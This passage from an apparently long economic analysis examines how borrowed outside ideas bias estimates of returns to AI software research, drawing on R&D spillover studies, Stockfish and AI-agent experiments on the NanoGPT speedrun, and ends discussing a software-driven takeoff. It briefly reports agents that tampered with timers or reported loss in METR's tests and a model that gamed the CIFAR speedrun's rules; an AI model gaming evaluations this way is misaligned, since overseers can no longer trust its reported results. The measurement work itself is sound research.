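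Ho and Whitfill's conclusion concerns a different kind of return from the model with two sources, so it does not contradict that model's result that leaving out outside research makes r too high. In the example with a β of 1 and a λ of 0.6, if the outside inflow of 0.3 comes from outside research effort that also grows by 0.3 a year, each 1 percent of extra outside effort speeds up the project by 1 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for its own effort. This makes r 0.6 if only the project's effort grows, and 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 if all research effort grows at the same rate. The measured value of 1.2 lies between them because outside effort grew, but more slowly than the project's own. It is too high as an estimate of what the project could do alone and too low as an estimate of what the whole field gets from its research.

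A company-based r of 0.96 therefore probably overstates the returns a company would get in isolation and understates the returns to all AI research. Errors in the other inputs may be just as large. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress that range from about threefold a year for the initial training of a model on text to tenfold a year for all software improvements combined. The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Tenfold a year is a continuous growth rate of 2.3, and using it in Ho and Whitfill's calculation would raise r to 2.

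The newest company-based estimate is also close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments all triple every year, which makes r exactly 1. They leave out growth in the computing power used to run AI systems as researchers and programmers, because they don't know its share of spending. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. At that pace, an input that made up a tenth of research spending would add about 0.9 to the yearly growth of effort and bring r well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues consider the omission reasonable because their figure for software progress dates from 2024, before this surge. An analyst who uses a more recent figure will have to include the computing power used for AI labor.

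Multiplying all effort by a constant changes comparisons between people and AI agents, even though it doesn't change r. METR calculates the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an agent at improving the speedrun. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, this budget is $3,300 if people need $2,500 for each 1 percent speedup, but it would be $14,400 if they needed $10,000 and $120 if they needed $1,000. Adding upstream research to the human cost would therefore make the agent look much better, even if it left r unchanged.

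The table shows the direction of each error, with figures from the calculations above. Many of the inputs are hypothetical, so the figures only show how large an error could be.

| Error | Effect on estimated r | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treating gains from new outside ideas as the result of the project's own effort | Too high for the project alone | 1.2 instead of 0.6 |
| Leaving earlier outside work out of cumulative effort | Too low | 0.5 instead of 4.8 |
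| Adding earlier outside work but assuming that none followed | Too high | 4.8 instead of 1.1 |
| Taking a flat cost to mean that ideas aren't getting harder to find, when outside ideas or better tools are hiding it | Too high | No upper limit instead of 2, if λ is 1 |
| Treating catch-up as steady growth | Too high | 2.4 instead of 0.6 |
| Fitting one curve to catch-up and later progress | Too low | 0.7 instead of no upper limit, if costs were flat within each period |
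| Leaving out outside research that grows more slowly than a company's own | Too low for the field as a whole | 0.96 instead of 1.5 |
| Leaving out outside research that grows at the same rate as a company's own | None for the field as a whole | 0.96 either way |
| Leaving out a fast-growing input, such as computing power for AI coding | Too high | 1 instead of a value well below 1 |

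## Separating own effort from borrowed knowledge by statistics

Economists face the same problem when they measure what companies gain from research. A company learns from its own laboratories and from competitors, suppliers and universities, but its accounts show only its own spending. Since the 1960s, economists have tried to separate the two sources by comparing companies or industries with access to different amounts of outside research.

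### Own research and the outside pool

*The Search for R&D Spillovers* (Griliches, 1998), a survey first published in 1992, sets out a simple model. A company's output depends on its workers and machines, its accumulated past spending on research and development (R&D), and a pool of outside knowledge.

Griliches warns against confusing borrowed ideas with cheap purchases. If computer makers improve their machines faster than they raise prices, their customers become more productive without learning anything from computer research. A true spillover occurs when one industry's researchers use another's results. Camera makers and scientific instrument makers may buy little from each other and still learn a lot from each other's work. The speedrun benefits from both better tools, such as PyTorch, and borrowed ideas, such as those behind Muon. An analyst who measured outside research by counting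 papers would miss the gains from better tools.

Companies in the same industry draw on roughly the same pool of knowledge, so comparing them at one moment can't show how much the pool is worth. The analyst needs companies with different pools, and so must decide whose research is relevant to whom. Industry categories are a poor guide to this, and Griliches gives the example of asking whether leather is closer to food or to textiles.

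Jaffe (1986), in *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D*, measured closeness with patents, which patent offices sort into technology classes. If s is the share of a company's patents in each class, the closeness of companies i and j is

closeness = Σ(sᵢ × sⱼ) / √(Σsᵢ² × Σsⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all the classes. Closeness is 1 if the two companies have the same mix of patents and 0 if they have no class in common. Suppose company A has half its patents in cameras and half in lenses, while all of company B's are in cameras. Their closeness is 0.5 / √(0.5 × 1) = 0.71. If B has a research stock of $100 million, it adds $71 million to A's pool.

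The measure gives no weight to research in other classes, even if it proves useful. A similar rule for papers would have given numerical analysis little weight in the speedrun, although Muon relies on a numerical method from 1933.

With a pool for each company, the analyst can estimate an equation such as

ln(output) = a × ln(own research stock) + b × ln(outside pool) + other terms

The coefficient a is the percentage by which output rises if the company's own research stock grows by 1 percent and the pool stays the same. The coefficient b is the percentage by which output rises if the pool grows by 1 percent and the company's own stock stays the same. If every company's research stock grows by 1 percent, output rises by a + b percent.

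The other terms include workers, machinery, a constant for each company and one for each year. The company constants remove lasting differences between companies, and the year constants remove booms and recessions that affect all companies. So b depends on whether a company's output grew unusually fast after research grew unusually fast among its technological neighbors.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, estimated an equation of this kind for 705 American companies and found that a was 0.043 and b was 0.191. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the work with 1,985 companies and data up to 2015, and found that a was 0.015 and b was 0.236. By these later estimates, doubling a company's own research stock would raise its output by 1 percent, and doubling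 the pool would raise it by 18 percent.

A dollar of a company's own research still raises its output more than a dollar of outside research, because the outside pool is so much larger. In the years up to 2001, the median company in Lucking and colleagues' data had a research stock of about $32 million and a pool of about $41 billion. With those figures, an extra dollar of the company's own research raises its output about 80 times as much as an extra dollar in the pool. With the averages, which a few very large companies dominate, the ratio is about 6.

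### Learning from other companies' chips

The semiconductor industry offers a more direct comparison. As much as 90 percent of a new memory chip's early output can be defective, but experience can bring this below 10 percent. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, asked how much of that experience had to be a company's own. They used quarterly prices and shipments for 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of chips.

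They had no data on costs, so they inferred them. In their model, if two companies sell the same chip at the same price, the one with the larger market share must have lower costs. They then related costs to a measure of experience:

experience = own output + α × other output in the same country + γ × output in other countries

All three quantities are running totals. If α and γ are 0, a company learns only from chips it has made itself, and if they are 1, it learns as much from anyone else's chips as from its own. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ. A company therefore learned about three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip another company made, and whether the other company was foreign made no clear difference. Costs fell by about 20 percent each time experience doubled.

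But other companies together supplied more of the experience, because they made far more chips. If a company has made 10 million chips and the rest of the world has made 90 million, a weight of 0.3 makes the outside chips count as 27 million, nearly three times the company's own. The balance can differ even between similar products. In *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, Gruber (1998) found significant spillovers for another kind of memory chip but concluded that companies learned mainly from their own production.

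The speedrun may resemble the chip makers Irwin and Klenow studied. An hour of work on its code probably speeds it up more than an hour of research elsewhere, but outsiders work so many more hours that they still supply most of the ideas. If so, the speedrun's contributors could be very productive even though METR labels only a small share of the gains as invented.

Irwin and Klenow's estimates have weaknesses that would also affect a study of the speedrun. Their first method gave very imprecise weights, such as an α of 2.3 with a standard error of 3.2 for one generation of chips. The averages above come from a simpler version of the model, which they acknowledge may overstate spillovers. They also added a time trend, in case costs were falling for reasons unrelated to experience. This barely changed the average weights, but for the 1-megabit chip the estimated fall in cost per doubling of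 experience dropped from 18 percent to 1 percent. Total output to date can only rise over time, so the data can't always separate the effect of experience from a time trend.

### Using tax changes to isolate cause

A company may do well at the same time as its technological neighbors do more research, even if neither causes the other. For example, a surge in demand for phone cameras would raise every camera company's sales and lead them all to do more research. The same could happen in AI if a popular new model attracted more researchers to the field and more volunteers to the speedrun in the same month.

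Bloom and colleagues dealt with this by using changes in federal and state tax incentives for research. Lucking and colleagues describe the procedure, which starts by calculating the after-tax cost of research in each state and year. The inventors' locations on a company's patents show where it does its research, and so how much a tax change affects it. The average of this cost across a company's neighbors, weighted by closeness, predicts how much research those neighbors will do. The regression then uses only the part of the pool that taxes predict.

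Economists call such a variable an instrument. If a state makes research cheaper for a company's neighbors by cutting taxes, the pool of knowledge the company can borrow grows for a reason unrelated to its own prospects. The method would fail if states tended to cut these taxes just when local industries were starting to grow quickly.

In Lucking and colleagues' data, using the tax changes raised b from 0.236 to 0.287, so common shocks had not inflated the estimated effect on output. But the coefficient for companies' stock-market value fell from 0.324 to 0.102, so common shocks did seem to have inflated that estimate. An analyst couldn't have known in advance which of the two correlations to trust.

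Both studies find that most of the benefit of research goes to others. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the total return is at least twice the return to the company that pays for the research, and Lucking and colleagues estimate returns of 58 percent to society and 14 percent to the company. These figures account for the harm to competitors, who may lose customers to a better product. The speedrun largely avoids this complication because every contributor can build on the latest record.

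### Absorptive capacity

The regression treats own and outside research as separate inputs, but a company may need its own researchers to use other people's ideas. In 1989, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the name "absorptive capacity" to the ability to recognize and apply ideas from elsewhere. They argued that research builds this ability as well as producing new ideas. A company may therefore do more research as the supply of outside knowledge grows. Philippe Aghion and Xavier Jaravel explain in a 2015 paper that it may even do more than it would without spillovers.

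In the speedrun, for example, Srivastava spent two days tuning Polar Express. A newcomer to the code would probably have taken longer, or given up before the method helped.

If own effort and outside knowledge multiply, some of the gain from increasing both can't be attributed to either alone. Suppose a project makes 1 unit of progress a month. Doubling its effort would raise this to 2 units, tripling the outside knowledge it can use would raise it to 3, and doing both would raise it to 6. Of the 5 extra units, 1 would have come from more effort alone and 2 from more knowledge alone. The other 2 require both. Taking logarithms attributes 39 percent of the growth to effort and 61 percent to knowledge, but only because the formula splits the joint part between them.

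Absorptive capacity causes a further problem, because the benefit of outside knowledge then depends on how much research the company does. An analyst can allow for this by adding a term to the regression:

c × ln(own research stock) × ln(outside pool)

The effect of a larger pool is then b + c × ln(own research stock), so it differs from company to company. Jaffe found a positive interaction. Companies with research-intensive neighbors produced more patents per dollar of their own research, and the companies that did the most research benefited most. On net, other companies' research lowered the profits and market value of companies that did much less research than average.

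The exponent φ in the two-source model may therefore not be constant. Contributors who stopped experimenting for a year might find it harder to pick out the useful papers when they returned. An estimate of φ from a busy period would overstate how much the project could borrow when few people were working on it.

### Stockfish and NNUE

The chess engine Stockfish is a useful test case because it is a public project, like the speedrun, but has a much better record of effort. Developers submit changes to Fishtest, a network of computers that tests whether each change makes the engine stronger. Fishtest counts both failed and successful changes, whereas the speedrun's history lists only the successes.

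Erdil and colleagues measured Stockfish's research effort by the number of tests completed per day. For efficiency, they used its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. A faster computer also raises the rating, so they could convert Elo points into an equivalent increase in computing power:

efficiency gain = e^(Elo gain / 143)

By this formula, 99 Elo points equal one doubling of efficiency. They fitted a version of the Jones equation, with a random element that allowed occasional large jumps, to 255 observations of efficiency. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

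Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats this as weak evidence against a software-driven takeoff. The evidence is very weak, since the estimate is little more than one standard error from 1.

Dividing the growth rates gives a very different r of 2.4, since efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and tests by 23 percent. The fitted values suggest that this is too high because Stockfish's progress was slowing, while the formula assumes steady growth. With λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, the yearly change in the logarithm of the growth rate would be 0.39 × 0.23 − 0.48 × 0.55 = −0.17.

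Neither estimate separates Stockfish's own ideas from imported ones, and the project imported a major one in 2020. NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network") uses a small neural network to judge which side is winning, and saves time by recalculating only the parts that a move affects. Stockfish had previously used rules that programmers wrote and tuned by hand. Yu Nasu invented NNUE in 2018 for programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Hisayori Noda adapted it for Stockfish. When the developers adopted it in August 2020, their tests showed a gain of more than 80 Elo points.

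A gain of 80 points multiplies efficiency by e^(80/143) = 1.75, which is about a year's progress at Stockfish's average pace. Removing this gain lowers the ratio of growth rates only slightly, from 2.4 to about 2.2, because it is spread over the eleven years that Erdil and colleagues cover. But contributors have continued to improve the network since 2020, and those gains also depend on Nasu's idea, so its full contribution is probably much larger than 80 points.

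The effect on the fitted estimate is harder to predict. The model has no variable for outside ideas, so the fit counts the jump as a lucky result of Stockfish's own testing. The model allows for occasional jumps, so a single one need not shift λ or β much. The pace of progress after the jump may matter more. With β at 0.48, a 1.75-fold gain in efficiency should make each later test about 23 percent less productive. If NNUE gave developers a fresh set of easy improvements, progress would have slowed less than this, and the fit would understate how quickly ideas were getting harder to find, making β too low and r too high. An analyst could check by fitting the periods before and after August 2020 separately, although each fit would have fewer observations.

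A steady flow of smaller ideas from other chess programs would bias r in the same direction. If outside knowledge grew in step with Stockfish's efficiency, the regression would combine their effects, and the estimated β would equal the true β minus φ × g_B / g_A. For example, if outside ideas added 0.1 a year to the growth of the project's pace, the true β would be 0.48 + 0.1 / 0.55 = 0.66, and r would be 0.6 instead of 0.83. An inflow of 0.2 would lower r to about 0.5.

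Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that a measure of effort may miss research in adjacent fields. They also had no instrumental variable for the number of tests, so if developers run more tests when they see promising ideas, the estimated effect of testing on progress will be too high.

For four other kinds of software, they measured effort more broadly, by the number of people publishing on the subject. This count includes many of the people a single project would borrow from. Their central estimates of r were 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems. These estimates are much less certain than the one for Stockfish because each relies on just one average growth rate for efficiency.

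### What a speedrun regression would need

A regression that separated contributors' effort from outside research could take this form, for each project and month:

ln(growth rate of efficiency) = λ × ln(hours) + φ × ln(outside knowledge) − β × ln(efficiency) + project constant + month constant

The analyst would first need to know when each relevant paper and software release became available. The rule for relevance can't depend on what later worked. Counting only the papers and releases that contributors used would be circular, because every item on the list would have helped by definition. One option is to use a version of Jaffe's measure of closeness, comparing the topics of new papers with the parts of the code that contributors had changed before those papers came out.

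The analyst would also need logged hours, because METR's hours are estimates. Random errors in the estimates would weaken the measured relationship between effort and progress, which would pull λ toward zero and lower r.

The most important requirement is data from several projects. A single project's contributors can all read the same papers at the same time, a limitation Griliches also describes for companies in one industry. The project's outside knowledge changes only over time, as do its contributors' experience and the quality of their tools, so it is hard to tell which of these changed its efficiency. With several projects, the analyst can check whether those best placed to use a new release sped up more than the others.

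FlexAttention could have provided such a test. It was useful for the NanoGPT speedrun, which trains on long text, but probably not for the speedrun on small images. Suppose that in the months after its release, the text project's monthly gain rose from 3 to 5 percent and the image project's from 2 to 2.5 percent. The text project's pace would have grown by a factor of 1.67 and the image project's by 1.25. The ratio of these factors, 1.33, would estimate FlexAttention's effect on the text project's pace, if nothing else had affected the two projects differently.

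That condition is hard to meet. Jordan worked on both speedruns and carried Muon from one to the other, so a gain in the text project could soon speed up the image project. Contributors may also move to whichever project has just received a useful new tool. The hours spent on that project would then rise along with its outside knowledge, making their effects harder to separate.

METR's effort estimates cover 82 records, which may be too few for a regression with three main variables if those variables move together. Erdil and colleagues show that if two variables have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for separating their effects is the actual number multiplied by (1 − ρ²). In data on the US economy from 1948 to 2014, the correlation between productivity and the number of researchers was 0.974, which reduced 67 annual observations to about 3 effective ones. Erdil and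 colleagues couldn't even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

The speedrun's efficiency and the stock of outside research have both risen throughout its history. If their correlation were 0.97, the 82 records would separate their effects only about as well as 5 uncorrelated observations. Leaving out the first 19 records, to avoid the catch-up period, would reduce this to about 4. Another difficulty is that in months without a record, the growth rate is zero and has no logarithm. The analyst could use longer periods, but would then have even fewer observations.

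Holidays might serve as an instrumental variable for effort. Volunteers probably have more time for the speedrun when they are off work, and paired-head attention, for example, came out of a Christmas break. The timing of new papers usually has little to do with the volunteers' vacations, so extra progress during these weeks would mostly reflect their own effort. However, two years include only a few such breaks. An analyst who can use AI agents instead of volunteers could assign effort and access to outside ideas at random.

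## Cutting a research effort off from outside ideas

An experimenter can't make volunteers forget a paper, or rerun two years of the speedrun with a different set of papers available. AI agents, which are language models that write code and run experiments by themselves, allow something close to this. An experimenter can start many copies of one agent from the same record, block access to later work, log all the resources the agents use and the ideas that fail, and repeat the run to see how much of the result was luck.

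Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes tests from August 2026 in which an agent could see only its own working folder, the training text and its programming tools. Its only outside connection was to the language model that controlled it. But blocking the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training, and models are trained on a large part of the published literature.

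### METR's runs from record 78

In July 2026 METR tested six models on the speedrun, starting from record 78 of March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 chips for its experiments. In most runs the experiments used 70 to 90 percent of the budget, and METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less of it.

When an agent tries hundreds of variants, some do well by chance, and it tends to keep those. METR therefore reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. Those of the best two models shrank to about 1.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

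In earlier versions of METR's test, agents tried to tamper with the timing or the reported loss, so METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files the agents couldn't edit.

The speedrun's maintainer then reviewed the changes. The table shows the larger ones, with METR's estimates of their gains from before the final recheck.

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
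| Opus 4.8 | Shorten the training schedule from 1,450 to 1,390 steps and give the last stage a larger share of it | 0.6–0.8% | Merge |
| Opus 4.8 | Use a shorter attention window in the last stage | 0.6% | Merge, but less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Train past the end of the schedule and stop as soon as the loss touches the target | 0.55% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Average the output layer's weights over recent steps | 0.5% | Merge |
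| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating part of the network when the loss is almost at the target | 0.5% | Reject as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Load the training text more efficiently | 0.4% | Merge |

The maintainer would have merged about 70 percent of the agents' ideas. Those ideas accounted for roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, which leaves gains of about 0.9 and 0.5 percent, respectively. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster data loading best but described most of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models.

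### The expenditure horizon

METR summarizes each run by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same gain. The agent does better on smaller budgets, and people do better on larger ones. The agent's costs include its experiments and its use of the language model.

Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300. For that money, the agent made training 1.3 percent faster, as people would have at METR's rate of $2,500 for each 1 percent. By the end of its $10,000 budget, the agent had reached only about 1.5 percent, while people would have reached 4 percent. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. The four models that made any real progress had horizons of $600 or more, and the other two had a horizon of zero.

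METR explains the flattening by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches will clear them quickly, and running it again won't double the harvest. People work more slowly but can reach higher. By the same reasoning, an agent should find less to improve in code that other agents have already worked on, and record 78 already contained some improvements by agents.

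The horizon helps a laboratory decide whether to spend its next few thousand dollars on people or agents. It doesn't separate a project's own research from borrowed ideas, because both people and agents use published work without paying for it. The agent's cost also excludes the cost of training its model, which learned from that work.

### Records that the models remembered

METR had first tried starting agents from record 12, the FlexAttention record of November 2024. An agent using Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, "Let me apply known speedrun improvements," and then added changes from records 14 and 19. When METR asked, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 could both name later records. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but it made changes very similar to those in records 18, 22 and 24.

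The training data contained answers to the test, which researchers call contamination. Contamination makes an agent look like a better researcher than it is, so METR didn't use these runs as evidence.

Record 78 was a safer starting point because it was newer than the training data of every model except Opus 4.8, whose data ran to May 2026. When METR asked the models about later records, none showed any knowledge of them, including Opus 4.8. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since GPT-5.5's run from record 12 suggests a model can use a remembered idea without naming its source. Developers may also have trained their models on the speedrun itself. OpenAI uses a version of it to evaluate models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains on the task.

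Even a test with no contamination would not show what an agent can do without other people's ideas. A knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, excludes only later work. GPT-5.5's cutoff was December 2025, so its training data could have included *The Polar Express*, *Cautious Weight Decay* and decades of older research. It could also pick up newer ideas from the starting code, which already contained Bigram Hash Embedding. One of GPT-5.5's better contributions was weight averaging, which was already a well-known technique.

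An isolated agent's gains therefore fit the counterfactual definition of internal gains, in which a project keeps all the ideas published before a certain date. Under the accounting definition, many of those gains would still count as imported or adapted. Some may also be catch-up, because a model trained on thousands of papers may know methods that the contributors never tried, and could make quick progress by working through them.

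Testing an agent on unpublished research also avoids contamination. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) calls this a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the same problem as a human team whose paper isn't yet public, so the answer can't be in its training data. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a six-day shadow evaluation. An agent using Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two teams preparing conference papers. The agent did a lot of engineering but made no substantive progress on either problem, and experts rejected both of its papers. Two problems are a small sample, and the agent could still draw on all the older literature.

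### Prime Intellect's agents, with and without the internet

Prime Intellect used a different track of the speedrun, in which contributors may change only the optimizer and a few related settings, such as the learning rate. They compete to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. These rules remove most of the engineering and leave a narrower search for better training methods.

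Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the first experiment, in which one agent used GPT-5.5 and another used Opus 4.7. The agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. When they started, the best public record was 3,225 steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the archive of the runs. The agents could read the competition's open proposals, which contained code that other people had submitted but the maintainers hadn't yet accepted.

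By the second main session, both agents had reached about 3,040 steps. People then overtook them, but in a further session the agents built on the newer human methods and reached 2,930 and 2,950 steps, ahead of the best human result of 2,990.

One of those methods, a Muon variant called Contra-Muon, appeared in an open proposal while the agents were working. The logs show that the Opus agent found it only because Prime Intellect had to restart the agent after it stopped working, and the agent then downloaded the latest proposals. Neither agent reliably checked for new proposals. An experiment that gives agents access to new work therefore also has to record whether they read it.

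Prime Intellect also ran a session in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. This was stricter than cutting the agents off from new research, because it also ruled out old ideas that nobody had tried in the speedrun. The result suggests that these two agents couldn't invent a useful optimizer on demand, but it doesn't show how much progress they would have made with the literature available on the first day.

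The August experiment came closer to testing that. Prime Intellect ran 18 models without internet access, in 153 runs lasting up to about nine days. The agents started from code that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human result, still an open proposal, needed 2,600, a gap of 690 steps. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, a reduction of 564, which closed 82 percent of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 percent, Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent and GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent.

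Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. The models mostly found the same ideas, all similar to published ones, and the better models won by testing them more carefully. These models repeated experiments with borderline results, removed changes that had stopped helping and retried ideas that had failed in an earlier version of the code. Of the four components of a gain, the ideas mostly came from outside, and the agents did the implementation, the tuning and the work of finding out what helped.

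The 82 percent is hard to interpret as independent progress. Prime Intellect deliberately allowed the models to have different knowledge cutoffs, so a newer model may have been both more capable and better informed about recent optimizers. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one after about a day, so the published scores are the best of several attempts.

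GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. It reached 2,950 steps in May with access to open proposals and 3,234 in August without access. The difference of 284 steps may reflect more than the value of outside ideas. In May the agent also had about two weeks, could use the other agent's findings and got occasional help from Prime Intellect's staff, who intervened about 100 times across the two agents. In August its best run lasted 1.1 days.

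Prime Intellect changed access directly by giving a few agents a tool for searching papers. The agents without it seemed slightly more creative. There were too few of these runs to measure an effect, but they suggest that more access to the literature could make an agent's research narrower.

The gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 shows how quickly METR's July results went out of date. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reported a similar difference on the CIFAR-10 image speedrun that same month. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve the record, while Fable made training 7.6 percent faster, although people had to regrade its solution because some of its other gains came from exploiting the rules. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called it the automated AI research intern he had wanted.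 METR's and Prime Intellect's runs took place in July and August, before that release, so they can't show how much such a model would achieve in isolation.

### Tests against the human history

In *NanoGPT-Bench*, the AI company Intology compared three coding agents with people who had started from the same point. With no internet access and about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips, the agents recovered 9.3 percent of the progress that people had made in five months. The agents used most of their computing to tune settings. Two of them often discussed changes to the training algorithm but tended to avoid implementing them.

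Part of the shortfall may be because people could read new papers during those five months and the agents couldn't. If a third of the human gain depended on outside work from that period, an isolated group of equally capable people would have made only two thirds of the progress, and the agents' score against that group would be 9.3 / 0.67 = 14 percent. The agents would still be far behind, but the original 9.3 percent would reflect both their lack of ability and their lack of access to new work. If the agents' training data included some of the records, that would have inflated their score.

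An older benchmark controlled the agents' information more directly. Zhao and colleagues gave agents the code for one early record and asked them to match the next. Some agents got no hints, while others got one or more of three hints: pseudocode (an outline of the change in simplified code), a description in words, and a short imitation of a research paper. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent of the human speedup on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40 percent with pseudocode and up to 46 percent with all three hints.

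These models are from early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the design is still useful because it changes only the information the agent gets and keeps the starting code and search budget the same. The hints were more helpful than a real literature would be, though, because the agent learned from them which idea would work, whereas a contributor who reads new papers has to find that out.

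Information didn't always help. DeepSeek's R1 model generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs. When Zhao and colleagues added PyTorch's own explanation of the tool on the FlexAttention record, which may have been newer than the models' training data, the share of the speedup that o3-mini recovered fell from 10 to 6 percent. An agent that isn't capable enough to use an outside idea doesn't benefit from access to it, much like a company that lacks its own researchers.

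Another early experiment started from the record code of August 2025. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, had o3, another OpenAI model, write about 900 versions of the code, building on the most successful ones. The best version cut the training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds, or 1.4 percent, mainly by storing some of the model's weights in a 16-bit format. This was a real improvement over the human record, but the method was already standard practice, so an isolated search had again found a new use for a known idea.

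### Records credited to AI agents

The table lists the four records that the speedrun's history credited jointly to people and AI agents by April 2026.

| Record | Agent | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Better division of work among the chips, and adjustable shortcuts between layers |
| 60 | Locus | Faster code for calculating the loss |
| 69 | Aster | More efficient use of the chips' memory |
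| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter sequences early in training |

METR labeled all four records imported or adapted, and none deep. This is weak evidence that agents are less inventive than people. About a third of the records since January 2025 were inventions, so four records chosen at random would include no inventions about (2/3)⁴ = 20 percent of the time.

These records show that agents can contribute to the real competition, but not how well an isolated agent would do. The agents started from recent human work, and METR doesn't know how much people directed them.

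### A randomized experiment

To measure diffusion, an experimenter would have to vary access to new ideas while keeping the agent, starting code and budget the same. For example, the experimenter could start copies of a model whose training data ended in December 2025 from the records of March, May and July 2026. Every copy would get a searchable library of the papers and software available on its starting date. A random half would have only that library throughout the run, and the other half would also receive what outsiders published over the next three months.

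A run might last only five days, so the experimenter would have to release the three months of new work in stages, perhaps one month's worth after each quarter of the budget. All the agents should use the same search tool, because the tool itself may change how they work. Reading should count toward the budget. At the end, someone who doesn't know which library an agent had should rerun its code on the same chips.

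Two more groups would help explain the result. One would receive new papers on unrelated subjects, to show whether extra reading distracts the agents. The other would receive the relevant papers and the later speedrun records, which the first two groups must not see. Suppose the average gains were as follows.

| New material during the run | Average gain |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Unrelated papers | 1.8% |
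| Relevant papers and software | 3.0% |
| Relevant papers and software, plus later speedrun records | 4.5% |

Access to new outside work would have added 3.0 − 2.0 = 1 percentage point, a third of the agents' gain with that access. This is the effect of diffusion on the project. The second row suggests that the ideas themselves added slightly more, about 1.2 points, but that the extra reading reduced the agents' gain by 0.2 points. Access to other people's speedrun records would have added a further 1.5 points. An experiment that gave agents the whole internet would combine the effect of those records with that of field-wide diffusion.

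The experiment needs several starting dates because outside ideas arrive unevenly. If the only starting date fell just before a release like FlexAttention, the experiment would greatly overstate the usual benefit of new work. The experimenter could also vary the budget within each group. If doubling the budget helped more when agents had access to new papers, the agents' own effort and outside ideas would be complements, as research on absorptive capacity suggests.

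The experiment would need many runs because results vary between runs of the same model. In Prime Intellect's August tests, two such runs were typically about 54 steps apart after a day. If results follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of a single run is about 48 steps. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 60 steps (about 2 percent of the training run) between two groups, an experimenter would need about 10 runs in each group. Detecting a 30-step difference would take about 40 runs in each. At METR's $10,000 a run, the two comparisons would cost $200,000 and $800,000. Single runs of six models, like METR's, could not have detected differences this small.

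Randomization would remove the main problem with the GPT-5.5 comparison, but all the agents would still have been trained on the older literature, so the experiment would measure the value of new ideas rather than of the whole stock of ideas. Training a model only on much older text would exclude more of those ideas, but would probably also make the model a worse programmer. Comparing existing models with different cutoffs has the same drawback, because newer models differ from older ones in much more than the text they were trained on.

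The new papers would also contain traces of the speedrun. *The Polar Express* improved a method that came from the competition, and a later paper might describe a record that the agents aren't supposed to see. Removing every such paper would also remove real outside research. The library would also lack private conversations, such as the one that brought Bernstein's draft to Jordan.

The result would apply only to agents, because people may gain more or less from the same papers. A human contributor can read only a few closely, while an agent can search thousands but may not recognize which one matters. The result also depends on the budget. Contributors put roughly $250,000 worth of work into the speedrun over two years. An agent with $10,000 might never run out of older ideas to try, so the experiment could show little benefit from new papers even if a project cut off for years would eventually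 stall without them.

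## What the confound means for a software-driven takeoff

A software-driven takeoff requires r to stay above 1 once AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips. But a project that borrows ideas has more than one r. In the earlier hypothetical example, the measured r was 1.2, while the return was 0.6 on the project's own research and 1.6 on research by the whole field. The r that governs the feedback loop depends on who automates research and whether ideas continue to spread.

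### A company with little left to borrow

Suppose one company automates its research and gets far ahead, while everyone else works at the old pace. If its AI does a year's worth of research in five weeks, outsiders publish only five weeks' worth of papers in that time, so borrowed ideas soon make up a tiny part of the company's progress. This is the argument for using the internal r.

In the earlier example, β is 1, λ is 0.6 and outside ideas add 0.3 a year. Before automation, efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year. After automation, the AI workforce grows in step with efficiency, so the growth rate changes each year by

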